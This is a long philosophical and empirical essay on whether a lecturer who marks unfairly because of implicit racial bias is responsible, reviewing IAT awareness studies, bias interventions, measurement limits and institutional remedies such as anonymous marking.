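P cannot switch off her bias at will, but Holroyd and colleagues point out that we hold people responsible for many things they do not directly control. Holroyd and Kelly (2016), in *Implicit Bias, Character, and Control*, make a similar point about character. Patience and generosity take time and practice to develop, and we still praise people for having them even though nobody can acquire them just by deciding to.

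Holroyd and Kelly propose that ecological control is what matters. They take the term from the philosopher Andy Clark. According to the definition quoted in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a person takes ecological control when she reflectively decides to manipulate her mental states or her environment to shape how she thinks. For example, she might arrange her office to make procrastinating harder.

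P could do something similar when she sits on a hiring panel. She could agree on the criteria with her colleagues beforehand and check each candidate against a written list, which could help her catch a judgement that the evidence does not support. Or she could ask an administrator to remove the names from the applications. The checklist limits the bias's influence but leaves it active, whereas removing the names takes away much of what triggers it. P could use either method without changing the association.

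Levy replies in *Am I A Racist?* that people have much less control than Holroyd and Kelly suggest, because some techniques for countering implicit attitudes have weak effects and the changes rarely last. This is a good reply if P's only option is to retrain her mind, but it does not apply to anonymous applications, which keep information from her.

So both sides agree that P should take the names off, but they disagree about what follows if she does not. Suppose her department offers her anonymous marking in September, she turns it down because it is a nuisance, and she marks sixty essays in December. Levy would place any blame on her refusal in September and treat the December marks as its consequences. Holroyd and Kelly think her control over the bias is enough to make its operation in December open to moral evaluation as part of her character. The difference matters more if P accepts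 anonymous marking and the system fails without her knowledge. Levy then has nothing to blame her for. Holroyd and Kelly could give her credit for the precaution, but they would still need to say whether the remaining bias counts against her, since she did what she could to control it.

They also question whether a state has to be integrated before it can reflect on the agent. Their first argument uses an experiment in which people with strong egalitarian goals kept stereotypes in check better than others did, even when a distracting task left them little capacity for conscious effort. Automatic processes can therefore help people act on their values. But the automatic process that served people's values here was the one holding the bias back, so the experiment does not show that the bias itself was integrated with anything.

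Their second argument is more persuasive. No single association or habit could make someone a unified agent, but once she is one, we can evaluate her habits. We can then also ask whether her association of men with leadership reflects badly on her. Even if Levy is right that implicit attitudes do not help to unify a person, they could still be part of the person.

### Must a person be able to control the act at the time?

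A simpler argument for excusing P does not rely on Levy's psychological claims. Its premises are that P cannot control her implicit attitude, that the attitude causes the low mark, and that nobody is responsible for an act that she cannot control at the time. The philosopher Wesley Buckwalter rejects all three premises. The third is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can".

One of his examples comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock, but at five he goes to see a film in a cinema 65 minutes away. He can no longer keep his promise, but it would be strange to say that going to the cinema released him from it. Chituc and colleagues gave participants a similar story about a man who dawdles until he cannot reach a film on time. The participants blamed him for failing and agreed that he ought to be there by six, even though they accepted that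 he could no longer make it.

These men caused their own inability, so we could trace their responsibility back to an earlier choice, as Levy would with P's decision in September. Buckwalter and Turri therefore tested a case with no earlier choice. Michael, whose legs have been paralysed since birth, is alone in a park when a girl falls into a pond and starts to drown. Most participants said that Michael was obligated to save her and that he was unable to, but they strongly denied that he was to blame.

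Participants thus judged that Michael had an obligation he could not meet, but they did not blame him. If they are right, inability does not cancel every duty. This supports the view that P owes her students a fair mark whatever her psychology. It does not show that P is blameworthy, because participants excused Michael and blamed the man who missed the film for a situation he had brought about.

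Buckwalter's other main objection is that the argument is invalid, because even if P cannot control the attitude, she may still be able to control what it leads her to do. Someone who hears an insult may be unable to help getting angry, but she can usually stop herself from taking it out on a colleague. The objection is logically correct, but the angry person can feel her anger and knows when to be careful. P may have no such warning, so being able to control her actions may help her little unless she has already taken a precaution.

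### What the agent cares about

Control matters in all these arguments, but Brownstein (2015), in *Attributionism and Moral Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, thinks it is not essential for attributability. If a passenger accidentally steps on someone's toe in a crowded subway car, we learn nothing about his character. But if he does it while pushing towards his favourite spot by the window, we can fairly think he is a jerk, even if he did not notice the toe and was trying to avoid everyone's feet. This act reflects on him because it comes from something he cares about.

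For Brownstein, a person cares about something if it matters to her emotionally, and if this disposes her to feel, think and act in related ways in many different situations. She can be wrong about her own cares, because they are not defined by what she says or thinks she values. For example, Larry's partner might complain that Larry never listens, and Larry might interrupt to answer his phone. Taking a call is usually little evidence of what someone cares about, but if work also fills Larry's weekends and his conversation, taking this one shows how much work matters to him.

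Brownstein looks for both parts of a care, the emotion and the pattern, in implicit bias. In some experiments, people must decide quickly whether to shoot men who appear on a screen holding either guns or harmless objects. Participants who planned to think "safe!" whenever they saw a Black face showed less bias, whereas planning to think "accurate!" made no difference. This suggests that fear is involved. The evidence for a pattern is that people who give a CV a lower score when it has a woman's name on it are also likely to offer the applicant a lower salary and less mentoring. Brownstein concludes that such people care about the supposed superiority of men, even if they sincerely reject the idea.

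Levy would object that an isolated attitude at odds with everything else a person values does not show where she stands. Brownstein replies that a person's deepest attitudes can conflict. Holding two beliefs that one knows to be incompatible is irrational, but caring about two incompatible things need not be. P might care about treating her students fairly and also care in a way that favours white students, and both attitudes could be her own.

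The evidence for this is weaker than the theory needs. Many of the studies find correlations across a group of participants, whereas a care is a pattern in one person's life. We would need to see the same person's bias appear in different settings over a long period, and Brownstein agrees that studies following people over time would help. P's story includes some evidence of this sort, since she marks Black students down and is also less patient with them.

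Some philosophers would also say the emotions involved are too primitive. Agnieszka Jaworska distinguishes emotions like grief and gratitude, which involve understanding one's situation, from reflexes like the fear that makes a driver brake. Brownstein thinks many emotions fall in between. A student who knows she is well prepared for tomorrow's chemistry test can still be afraid of it without noticing. But her fear depends on her understanding what a test is and caring how she does.

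A more serious worry is that Brownstein holds people responsible for what they absorbed from their culture. He discusses a father who celebrates women's progress but admits in a magazine article that he objectifies women in his imagination. This habit might reflect the father himself or a society full of sexualised images of women. Its cultural origin cannot settle whether it is his, because he presumably learned his egalitarian values from other people too, and we readily call those his. But he has had the chance to think about those values and accept them, whereas the habit may have formed without his having any say.

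This matters more for blame than for attributability, and Brownstein claims only attributability. He accepts that even phobias and the effects of brainwashing might reflect on a person if they fit the pattern of a care. He doubts that people can reasonably be asked to justify their implicit biases, and he leaves open whether they deserve blame. Levy's view is fairly close to this. In *Am I A Racist?*, he discusses his own moderate bias on the IAT and says that his negative feelings are part of who he is and open to moral criticism. He concludes that he is clearly not a racist in the full sense, but is perhaps "a little bit racist".

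### Disowning an attitude

P does not endorse her bias, and many philosophers have thought this kind of alienation can excuse a person. The classic example is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug because of a desire he wishes he did not have. He seems less responsible than a willing addict who is happy with his desire.

As Gauthier explains in a review of *Implicit Bias and Philosophy, Volume 2*, Joshua Glasgow finds this puzzling when he applies it to prejudice. He asks why we should feel guiltier about the sexism in our own minds than about an uncle's sexism if we wholeheartedly reject both, as many of us do feel guiltier. His solution is that how far alienation excuses us depends on the kind and degree of harm. It largely excuses the unwilling addict, but does much less to excuse acts of prejudice or infidelity, which damage relationships. P could not defend an unfair mark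 by saying that she disowns the bias behind it, any more than an unfaithful husband could defend an affair by saying that he disowns his desires.

This fits many people's reactions, but it is less clear why harm should have this effect. The harm that P does to her students gives us a reason to want her to change, and may give her a duty to make up for it, but it does not make the bias any more hers. An unwilling addict can also do terrible damage to his family, and on Glasgow's view his alienation from the addiction should then presumably excuse him less.

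A special rule about harm may be unnecessary. Holroyd (2012) notes that the main defenders of theories like Frankfurt's present identifying with a motive as sufficient for responsibility, not necessary. If so, P's failure to identify with her bias removes one reason for holding her responsible, but other reasons may remain, such as her control over its effects.

Luc Faucher thinks the conditions of responsibility depend on who is judging. Holroyd and colleagues describe his view that victims of discrimination do not consider conscious intentions when they judge who is responsible, because the harm is the same either way, whereas perpetrators do. One of P's Black students, who lost a place on a graduate course by two marks, may not care what P intended, while P will care a great deal. Faucher suggests that perhaps neither side is mistaken, in which case no single set of conditions applies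 to everyone.

But if the student appeals, the university has to make one decision, and Faucher's view does not determine whose conditions its appeals committee should use. The student and P may also be answering different questions, since he may be judging what P owes him while she judges whether she deserves blame.

Another suggestion, from Faucher, is easier to apply. According to Gauthier, Faucher argues that someone who is conscious of a biased attitude and does nothing to neutralise its influence has not wholeheartedly rejected it. On this view, disapproving of a bias is not enough to disown it. If P turns down anonymous marking because it is a nuisance, she weakens her claim that the bias is not her own.

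### Three facts about the agent

Much of the disagreement about P comes down to three facts about her, which further evidence could help to establish:

- **Integration.** Would her implicit attitude change if she learned something that should change it, and does it fit with the rest of what she thinks? If not, Levy excuses her from direct responsibility.
- **Indirect control.** Could she arrange her work so that the attitude does not affect it? If so, Holroyd and Kelly think that her bias is open to moral evaluation, and Levy agrees that she may be to blame for not trying.
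- **Expression of cares.** Does the attitude involve her emotions and show itself across many parts of her life? If so, Brownstein thinks that the resulting acts reflect on her, whether or not she approves of them.

These questions can have different answers. Suppose P learns about her bias and switches to anonymous marking at once, but remains a little cold towards her Black students in conversation, where they cannot be anonymous. Her attitude is no better integrated than before, but she has taken control of its effect on the marks she gives and deserves credit for that. If the coldness is part of a wider pattern, it still reflects badly on her in Brownstein's sense, but it would be hard to blame her for it unless she could reasonably have done more.

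## Experiments on people: detecting and managing implicit attitudes

The case against Professor P assumes that introspection does not reveal her bias, but that she could detect it by other means and limit its effects. Psychologists have tested both assumptions. For years, the main evidence for the first was that people's IAT scores correlate only weakly with the feelings they report. *Tell Me Your Biases* (Gödderz, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of .24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

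But a poor match does not show that people are unaware of their reactions. As Levy suggests, they may notice a gut reaction but not count it as their real attitude. To find out whether people can detect such reactions, researchers have to ask about the reactions themselves.

### Predicting five test results

In a 2014 study, Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair asked students at a US university to predict their results on five IATs. The tests compared Black, Latino and Asian people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. The students first rated how warmly they felt towards various social groups. They then looked at the photographs from each test and predicted which group their result would favour and by how much, before taking any of the tests.

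The researchers correlated each student's five predictions with her five scores. Gödderz reports that these within-person correlations averaged .54 across four studies. The students predicted their scores about equally well whether the researchers described implicit attitudes as their true attitudes or as associations learned from their culture.

A within-person correlation shows only whether someone has predicted the relative strengths of their biases. Suppose P predicts a slight bias against Black people and an even slighter one against Asian people, and her test results show the same pattern, but with each bias three times as strong. Her correlation is 1, although she has underestimated every bias. Hahn's students seem to have made a similar mistake. On average they thought they were less biased than the other participants, which cannot be true of the whole group.

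Goedderz (also spelled Gödderz) and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, suggest that people avoid harsh labels for their social biases. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict their results on IATs that compared plain bread with croissants, cake and other baked goods. They predicted their own patterns about as well as people who had taken the tests on social groups, but were better at predicting how strong their preferences were relative to other people's. Participants tended to call social biases "mild" when they would have called a similar score for food "moderate" or "strong". So P might notice that she reacts differently to her Black students, tell herself that the difference is mild, and see no need to check her marks.

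*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies that used the original five tests. In every study, participants predicted their own patterns of results better than chance. The average within-person effect was b = .44, equivalent to a correlation of .44, or .56 after a statistical correction. The effect was smaller online (.27) than in the laboratory (.47).

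Hahn ran or supervised all 17 studies, so the meta-analysis does not show that an independent laboratory would get the same result. The 17 also include the original research, whose four studies are pooled and counted as one, but Gödderz found that the results hold without it. Selective publication is less of a concern because the team had not previously published 13 of the studies.

### One's own pattern or everybody's?

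The students might have predicted their scores without any self-knowledge. Somebody who knows American society could guess that most Americans will respond more favourably to children than to adults, and less favourably to Black people than to white people. If her own responses are typical, that guess will also fit her scores.

Hahn and colleagues checked this in two ways. In one study, they also asked participants to predict how the average student at their university would score. Participants' predictions about themselves explained some of the variation in their own scores that these guesses did not. Hahn and colleagues also paired each person's scores with the predictions of another participant chosen at random. In the meta-analysis, Goedderz and colleagues repeated this random pairing 1,000 times for each study. On average, a participant's scores had a correlation of .44 with her own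 predictions and .33 with another person's. In a model that included both, her own predictions had a weight of .36 and the other person's .21.

People therefore know something about their own results that a stranger does not, but much of their success comes from knowledge they share with strangers. Tastes in bread vary more from person to person than attitudes to social groups do, so participants in the baked-goods study had less of a shared pattern to rely on, but they still did about as well.

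Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, tried the same method with gender stereotypes, such as the association of men with mathematics and women with language. Their 86 participants did even better, with an average within-person correlation of .63. Someone could not learn from a gut feeling about women how strongly they associate men with mathematics, so the researchers suggest that people could instead notice how easily an association comes to mind. P could similarly think of a future star of her department and notice whom she pictures.

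However, people could do better than a stranger without introspecting. They could be inferring their scores from their past behaviour, as Berger suggests, or from the feelings they profess. The pooled data suggest that they do use their professed feelings. In a model that included both professed feelings and IAT scores, participants' predictions tracked the feelings (.43) at least as closely as the scores (.34). In the online studies, where professed feelings had almost no relationship with IAT scores, predictions were also less accurate. Participants must also have used something besides their professed feelings, because their predictions tracked their scores independently of those feelings, but it is disputed whether they did this by introspection or by some other inference.

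### Attitudes made in the laboratory

In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) tried to separate introspection from inference by teaching participants new attitudes towards unfamiliar targets, so that they had no stereotypes or memories to draw on. The researchers also pushed participants' implicit and explicit attitudes towards the targets in opposite directions.

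To see why this helps, suppose that P comes out of such an experiment with a good opinion of a stranger but a negative automatic reaction to him. If she can sense the reaction, she should predict a negative score. If she infers her score from her opinion, she will predict a positive one. With familiar groups, the two methods often lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction does not reveal which one she used. (Tests of whether language models can introspect face the same difficulty.)

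Across four studies with 4,448 participants, people's predictions of their implicit attitudes were either unrelated to their actual implicit attitudes or accurate only for those whose implicit and explicit attitudes agreed. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris published a fuller version in 2026 as *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, with eight experiments and 6,794 participants. They created the attitudes in two ways and measured them with the IAT and a second implicit measure. Participants' implicit attitudes often moved in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted.

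An earlier version, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, reports these effects in standardised units. Explicit attitudes shifted by 0.59 and implicit attitudes by 0.22 in the other direction. Participants' predictions shifted by 0.37, in the same direction as their explicit attitudes. The association between predicted and actual scores was .35 among people whose two attitudes agreed and .06 among those whose attitudes conflicted.

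These experiments are good evidence that people can and often do predict their scores by inference, but weaker evidence that people can never sense an attitude they have had for years. The implicit attitudes in the experiments were new, and they had shifted less than half as far as the explicit ones. Gödderz proposes that people become aware of an automatic reaction only if it produces a strong enough signal and they pay attention to it. An association that P absorbed over several decades might produce a stronger signal than one she picked up during an experiment.

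A small experiment offers some support for this. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, showed 204 participants a new stimulus either 30 times or not at all, too briefly for them to see it consciously. Only the participants who had been exposed to it accurately predicted their implicit attitudes towards it. Andreychik and Bayha conclude that repeated activation can make people aware of an implicit attitude, even if they are unaware of the activation. But the exposures alone would not make implicit and explicit attitudes differ, so participants could have noticed that they liked the stimulus and guessed that the test would show the same.

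The same limitation may apply to research that extends the prediction results to other tests. In *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (2023), Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues found that people can also predict their results on two other popular implicit measures. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) reports accurate predictions across different measures and prediction tasks. The original finding is therefore not limited to the IAT, but people could still be inferring their results, an explanation that Nudler, Morris and Kurdi develop in a further paper, *The explicit anchor*.

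Nobody has settled whether P could find her bias by introspection. *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* (Gawronski and Corneille, 2024) reviews the evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, of what caused them, or of how they affect behaviour, and finds surprisingly little strong evidence for any of these. The 2026 experiments add to the evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, at least for new attitudes.

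The argument about responsibility does not depend on settling whether P could introspect on her implicit attitude. She would have less of an excuse if she could, and inference may be enough if she could not. But she has to make the right inference, and her implicit attitude conflicts with her professed one, which is the situation in which the laboratory participants failed. If she reasons that she probably has no bias because she believes in equality, she will be wrong. She would do better to start from the research on people like her, or from an independent check of her marks.

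### Getting people to admit it

Asking people to predict their IAT scores also changes what they say about themselves. In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski (2019, *Facing one's implicit biases*) asked some participants to look at pictures of minority groups and predict how they would respond to them on future IATs. Making these predictions brought participants' explicit preferences closer to their implicit ones in the first three studies, and made participants more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased in the other three. It had these effects even when participants never took an IAT. Simply taking the test and receiving feedback had inconsistent effects.

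In the last study, Hahn and Gawronski asked some people only to pay attention to their spontaneous reactions to members of minority groups. This made them more willing to acknowledge their biases, by as much as predicting their scores did. Gödderz also found that feedback about racial bias surprises people until they have paid attention to their biased reactions. People who are surprised by their results, as Mahzarin Banaji was, may therefore have had reactions they could have noticed if they had looked for them. Kurdi and colleagues could reply that such exercises make people think harder about what biases they are likely to have.

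On either explanation, the exercise is short and needs no special equipment, so it would not be unreasonable to expect P to try it. She is also the kind of person it might work on. In the one study that examined this, it increased acknowledgement of bias among participants with strong goals of being unprejudiced, but not among those with weak ones. However, Hahn and Gawronski measured whether people acknowledged a bias, not whether they treated anyone more fairly afterwards. P could sincerely admit that she is biased and still give the same marks.

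### Changing the attitude or changing the procedure

To address her bias, P could try to get rid of the association. The first part of *Reducing implicit racial preferences* tested 17 brief interventions, and eight of them reduced implicit preferences for white people over Black people. The effective ones tended to show people examples that contradict the stereotype, repeatedly pair Black people with positive things, or teach strategies for overriding bias. Interventions that asked people to take someone else's perspective were generally ineffective, as were those that asked people to reflect on egalitarian values, which P has been doing for years.

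In the second part of the project, Lai, Skinner, Cooley and colleagues (2016) tested how long the improvements last. In two studies with 6,321 participants, all nine interventions, including a sham, reduced implicit preferences immediately, but none had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. The sham's immediate effect suggests that a lower score straight after an exercise does not prove that the exercise changed anyone's associations.

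This supports Levy's claim that changes to implicit attitudes rarely last, at least when the intervention is brief, but it doesn't show that the attitudes are fixed for life. Kurdi, Sanchez, Dasgupta and Banaji (2023) found that examples that contradict people's attitudes can make their implicit racial attitudes more neutral, though this depends strongly on whether they notice which groups appear with which qualities. Morehouse, in an essay defending the race IAT, also describes evidence of long-term change. Still, P cannot assume that an exercise she does in September will protect the students whose essays she marks in December.

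Anonymous marking is a form of ecological control that does not change the association, and its effect does not wear off in this way. It protects the sixtieth essay as well as the first, and nobody has to measure P's bias beforehand or test whether it has returned. The department can also make anonymity the default, so that this protection does not depend on P remembering to be careful.

Hiding students' names has limits. A student's topic or phrasing may still reveal who wrote an essay, and anonymity cannot correct marking criteria that are themselves unfair. P can therefore reliably manage one effect of her attitude, but not the attitude itself. This is enough to support the premise that she could limit the harm to her students, though it would not be enough if the complaint against her were that she still has the association.

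Changing the procedure can also help with detection. Suppose the department hides the names and the gap between the marks of its Black and white students shrinks. This would be some evidence that the names had been affecting the marks, although a change in the students or the essay questions could also explain this. The department would learn about the marks without first having to find out what is in P's mind.

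### What a score can prove about one person

Suppose a colleague learns of P's D score of 0.5 on the race IAT and blames her for the shortage of Black students at the top of the class. He would need to show that the score reflects a lasting attitude and that the attitude affected the marks she gave.

Part of any score is random error. Reliability measures how consistent a test is, from 0 to 1, and in Goedderz and Hahn's data it was .72 for a shortened IAT comparing Black and white people. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of scores across people, multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. If the standard deviation in P's department is 0.4, this gives:

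typical error = 0.4 × √(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.21

A 95% range extends about two typical errors either side of her score, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. She probably does associate Black people with negative evaluations more readily than white people, but the difference could be anywhere from very small to very large. This range also understates the uncertainty, because .72 reflects consistency within a single sitting, and people's scores vary further from day to day.

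The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a prominent critic of the IAT, compares it with intelligence tests on his blog, Replication Index. If an IQ test had a correlation of .6 with true intelligence, many people of above-average intelligence would score below average. Schimmack puts the share at 20%, but it would be nearly 30% if test scores and true intelligence both followed a bell curve. He thinks that the IAT is much less valid than an IQ test, and that test-takers should learn that a surprising result may be an error.

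Researchers also dispute whether the IAT measures a separate kind of attitude. In a 2025 joint project by researchers who disagree about implicit measures, Axt and colleagues modeled implicit and explicit attitudes as two underlying quantities and estimated the correlation between them at .41, which would make them related but distinct. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that this result depends heavily on the model's strong assumptions. If the objection is right, P's score may be a poor measurement of an attitude that she could also report, rather than evidence of a second, hidden one.

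Even a perfect measurement of P's attitude would not show how she marks. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found an average correlation of about .10 between people's IAT scores and their behaviour towards social groups, which means that differences in scores account for about 1% of the variation in behaviour. If P's score is above the median, and scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the probability that her behaviour is also more biased than the median is about 53%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

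Some of this weakness comes from measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. If the IAT has a reliability of .72 and the behaviour measure .5, dividing .10 by √(.72 × .5) gives an estimated underlying correlation of about .17. This is still far too weak to support a judgement about one person.

But a weak correlation does not show that implicit bias does little harm. Such correlations measure whether people with higher scores behave worse than people with lower scores. If everyone in P's department took three points off every Black student's essay, regardless of their own IAT score, the correlation within the department would be zero, but the students would still lose their places on graduate courses.

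Averages also cancel out much of the random error in individual scores. Morehouse points to robust associations between a region's average level of race bias and socially significant outcomes there. These associations do not prove that the attitudes cause the outcomes, since the region's history could explain both, but they are a reason to take the research seriously. P can reasonably conclude from studies of large groups that she is probably biased, even though her own score would be weak evidence of how biased she is.

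Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, in *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, argue that we should not equate bias that people are unaware of with bias on an implicit measure. P might score high on the IAT and still mark fairly, perhaps because she follows a strict marking scheme, while a colleague who scores zero might mark unfairly without realising it. So we should not blame or clear either of them on the basis of an IAT score, and both have reason to get their marking checked.

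## Duties without blame, and studies of what blame does

Suppose that Professor P's department discovers that her marking has kept Black students from getting places on graduate courses. The students need their marks corrected, whatever she knew or could control. Some philosophers therefore think that we should first ask who must put things right. Others, including Saul, worry that blame would only make people hostile, which psychologists can test.

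### Who should repair the harm?

Zheng proposes that when people act on implicit biases, we set aside the question of fault and share out the burdens of repair instead. *Bias, Structure, and Injustice* treats fault and the sharing of burdens as questions from different parts of philosophy. Whether P's marking reflects on her is a question about agency, and the answer depends on her psychology. Who should bear the burden of a harm is a question about justice, and it arises even when nobody has acted badly, because the students will bear the burden if nobody else does.

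Zheng holds that a person can fairly bear a share of the burden because of her role or because she was causally close to the harm. P might have to re-mark the essays and help change the department's policy, and she can start before anyone has decided whether she also deserves blame.

Zheng has two practical reasons for this order. Blaming people for implicit bias often provokes denial, and it is hard to show that bias affected any particular act, even when a pattern is clear. In a post on Brains, Zheng supports the second point partly with experiments by Richeson and Ambady. White women who expected to supervise a Black partner showed more implicit racial bias than those who expected the partner to supervise them. P is always in charge when she marks, so a test taken in another setting might underestimate her bias. Zheng concludes that we should not treat biases as things that people carry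 around with them and that we could use to sort the more biased from the less biased.

Zheng also worries that measuring individuals makes them complacent. Mann and Kawakami falsely told some students that they were getting better at evaluating Black people positively. These students then sat further from a Black partner, and showed more implicit bias, than students who believed they had not improved. In a comment on the post, Madva replies that any success can make people complacent, including successful institutional reform. A department that introduces anonymous marking, for example, may decide that its work is done.

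Fault is harder to set aside when several people have to divide the burden. If P refused anonymous marking because it was a nuisance, while a colleague asked for it and the university turned him down, it seems unfair to give them equal shares of the extra work. Zheng's proposal is more convincing as an account of why somebody must act now than as a complete account of who should do how much.

### Apologising without being at fault

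According to Holroyd and colleagues, Zheng thinks that a person harmed by implicit bias is owed an apology as well as compensation, even if nobody was at fault. Compensation is easier to understand, since a shop can replace a missing parcel without admitting carelessness. But an apology usually involves admitting that one did wrong, and someone who was not at fault could not sincerely admit this. If they say only that they are sorry about what happened, a stranger could say the same. Holroyd and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts Zheng's proposal still has to explain what kind of apology this would be.

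Fricker (2016), in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, suggests part of an answer, based on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret. This is the regret a person feels at having done something herself, which differs from a spectator's regret that it happened. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a passer-by did.

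Fricker thinks people are to blame for many of the prejudices they are unaware of, just as we blame selfish people who cannot see that they are selfish, because the fault is still theirs. Bad luck can sometimes remove the blame, but Fricker argues that the person then remains responsible in the way that agent-regret expresses, and that people can hold themselves and one another responsible in this way without finding fault.

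So P might tell a student, "I gave your essay a lower mark than it deserved, and I have corrected it." She would acknowledge what she did to him without saying she had been careless, and a stranger could not do this for her. Agent-regret explains why such an apology would make sense, but not why the student is entitled to one. Perhaps he is entitled to it because P told him, by giving him the low mark, that his work was weak, and she is the right person to take that back.

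### Blame that builds better agents

Manuel Vargas is more sympathetic to blame in general. As Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, he thinks our practices of praising and blaming are justified if they make us better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. He justifies the practice as a whole, and its rules then determine who deserves blame, whereas an older theory held that someone is blameworthy if blaming her would do good. On his view, the department presumably could not blame an innocent lecturer to make her colleagues behave better, because a practice that allowed this would be a poor way to teach people to respond to moral reasons.

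On Vargas's view, whether someone is a responsible agent also depends on her circumstances. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a stereotype causes stress and makes a person perform worse. If surroundings can weaken our ability to respond to reasons, P might be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. To count as one, she has to meet whichever standard of responsiveness would do most to develop this ability in people like us.

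Vargas (2017), in *Implicit Bias, Responsibility and Moral Ecology*, finds reasons both for and against holding people blameworthy when implicit biases contribute to what they do. "Moral ecology" is his term for the surroundings that support or undermine moral agency. According to Holroyd and colleagues, he worries that our surroundings do not yet give people the right support with implicit bias. If nobody in P's department discusses bias or compares marks, and everyone there would take blame as an insult, blaming her may teach her very little. Vargas accepts that this could change.

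The surroundings may not change, however, unless somebody objects, and Holroyd and colleagues suggest that blame could help to improve them. Holroyd's chapter defends a version of a rival theory by Victoria McGeer, on which being responsive to reasons includes being able to become sensitive to new ones. McGeer and Philip Pettit compare this to an immune system, which can learn to fight a new disease. On this view, P might not notice the problem with her marks today, but she is already a responsible agent if pressure from her colleagues would bring her to see it. Holroyd acknowledges a difficulty about which colleagues count. If everyone in the department marks as P does, nobody will press her, and critics she is unlikely ever to meet cannot help her much.

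*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* raises the more basic objection that Vargas's model is much less distinctive than it first appears, and so has all the defects of the older moral influence theory. One of those defects, in Holroyd's view, is that it seems coldly manipulative. P might reasonably want her colleagues to blame her because of what she did, rather than because blame is good for her.

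The department could also hold P responsible without blaming her. Baston (2022), in *The Nurturing Stance, Moral Responsibility, and the (Implicit) Bias Blind Spot*, borrows this idea from Daphne Brandenburg's work on psychiatric care. Suppose a patient throws a chair. The staff think he could not control himself, so they do not resent him, but they expect him to work on his self-control. Similarly, P's head of department could tell her that her marks are unfair and that she has to do better. Baston argues that such demands can help people with implicit biases, provided the demands respect the person's autonomy and competence. He concedes that some philosophers would call this a type of blame.

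Zheng's *Responding to Bias* makes a similar distinction, using terms P would know from teaching. A "summative" response, such as blame, is a judgement that someone has fallen below a moral minimum. "Formative" responses are appropriate because everyone's moral agency is limited and can improve. For P, the most useful formative criticism would probably be about how she organises her marking, not about her associations.

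### Procedures that work whoever is biased

Many employers have responded to the research on implicit bias by offering training that explains the problem and suggests ways to counteract it. Holroyd and colleagues object that this leaves individuals to deal with something the institution should address. People tend to think they are more objective than their peers, so P could sit through the training and conclude that it was meant for her colleagues. Even if the training changed her associations, the change might not last.

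The university only has to know that many of its staff will sometimes be biased, and then adopt procedures that produce fair results anyway, such as anonymous marking. It does not have to find out who is biased or when. It could also have a second person mark a sample of essays without seeing the first marks, and compare the results across groups of students each year.

Some of P's excuses are also reasons to hold the university responsible. Fricker notes that we blame a well-meaning assessor less if she was short of time or if her institution did not support other methods. If the university gave P only a weekend to mark sixty essays and offered no anonymous marking system, those facts reduce her blame and count against the university.

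The philosopher Sally Haslanger thinks that a focus on implicit bias misses much of what is wrong, because unjust outcomes often do not require anyone to be biased. In one of her examples, a city short of money cancels a bus route, and a worker who relied on it loses his job. Similarly, anonymous marking would not help a student whose essay is weaker because he has to work every evening.

Zheng agrees that such problems need collective action, but replies that individuals have to organise it, often making sacrifices to do so, and that we need a theory of individual responsibility to explain why they should. P may have a vote on whether her department adopts anonymous marking. The university's responsibility does not replace hers, because the university can only act if people like her propose procedures, vote for them and keep them going.

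### How people judge a bias the agent did not know about

Many of these arguments depend on how people actually blame one another. For *Do Theories of Implicit Race Bias Change Moral Judgments?* (2010), Cameron, Payne and Knobe ran two experiments, each with 92 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. Each student read one short story about a white person who believes in racial equality but sometimes treats African Americans unfairly. The story was about John deciding on promotions, Jane choosing tenants, or Jim grading essay exams. Jim's story is close to P's case.

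The researchers used three versions of the explanation. In the two that Madva describes, the character is either unaware of his dislike of African Americans or aware of it but struggling to control it. The third gave no explanation. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with four statements about whether he was morally responsible and whether others should punish him, blame him and hold him accountable. The researchers combined the ratings into a single score.

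The unaware character received the lowest responsibility scores, and the version of the story accounted for 13% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 19% in the second. Knowing about the dislike but having difficulty controlling it made no significant difference compared with giving no explanation. The second experiment also asked about other reactions, with these average ratings out of 5:

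| | Unaware of the dislike | Aware, but finds it hard to control | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant feels anger towards him | 1.94 | 2.43 | 2.80 |
| He could have controlled the bias | 3.03 | 3.77 | 3.74 |
| He intended to discriminate | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.40 |
| The act reflects his true self | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.07 |

Participants seem to have largely ignored the statement that the aware character had difficulty controlling his dislike. They rated his control as high as that of the character whose behaviour was left unexplained. Perhaps they thought that anyone who knows about their prejudice can overcome it with enough effort. If so, P should expect less sympathy once she has accepted her IAT result, however stubborn the association is.

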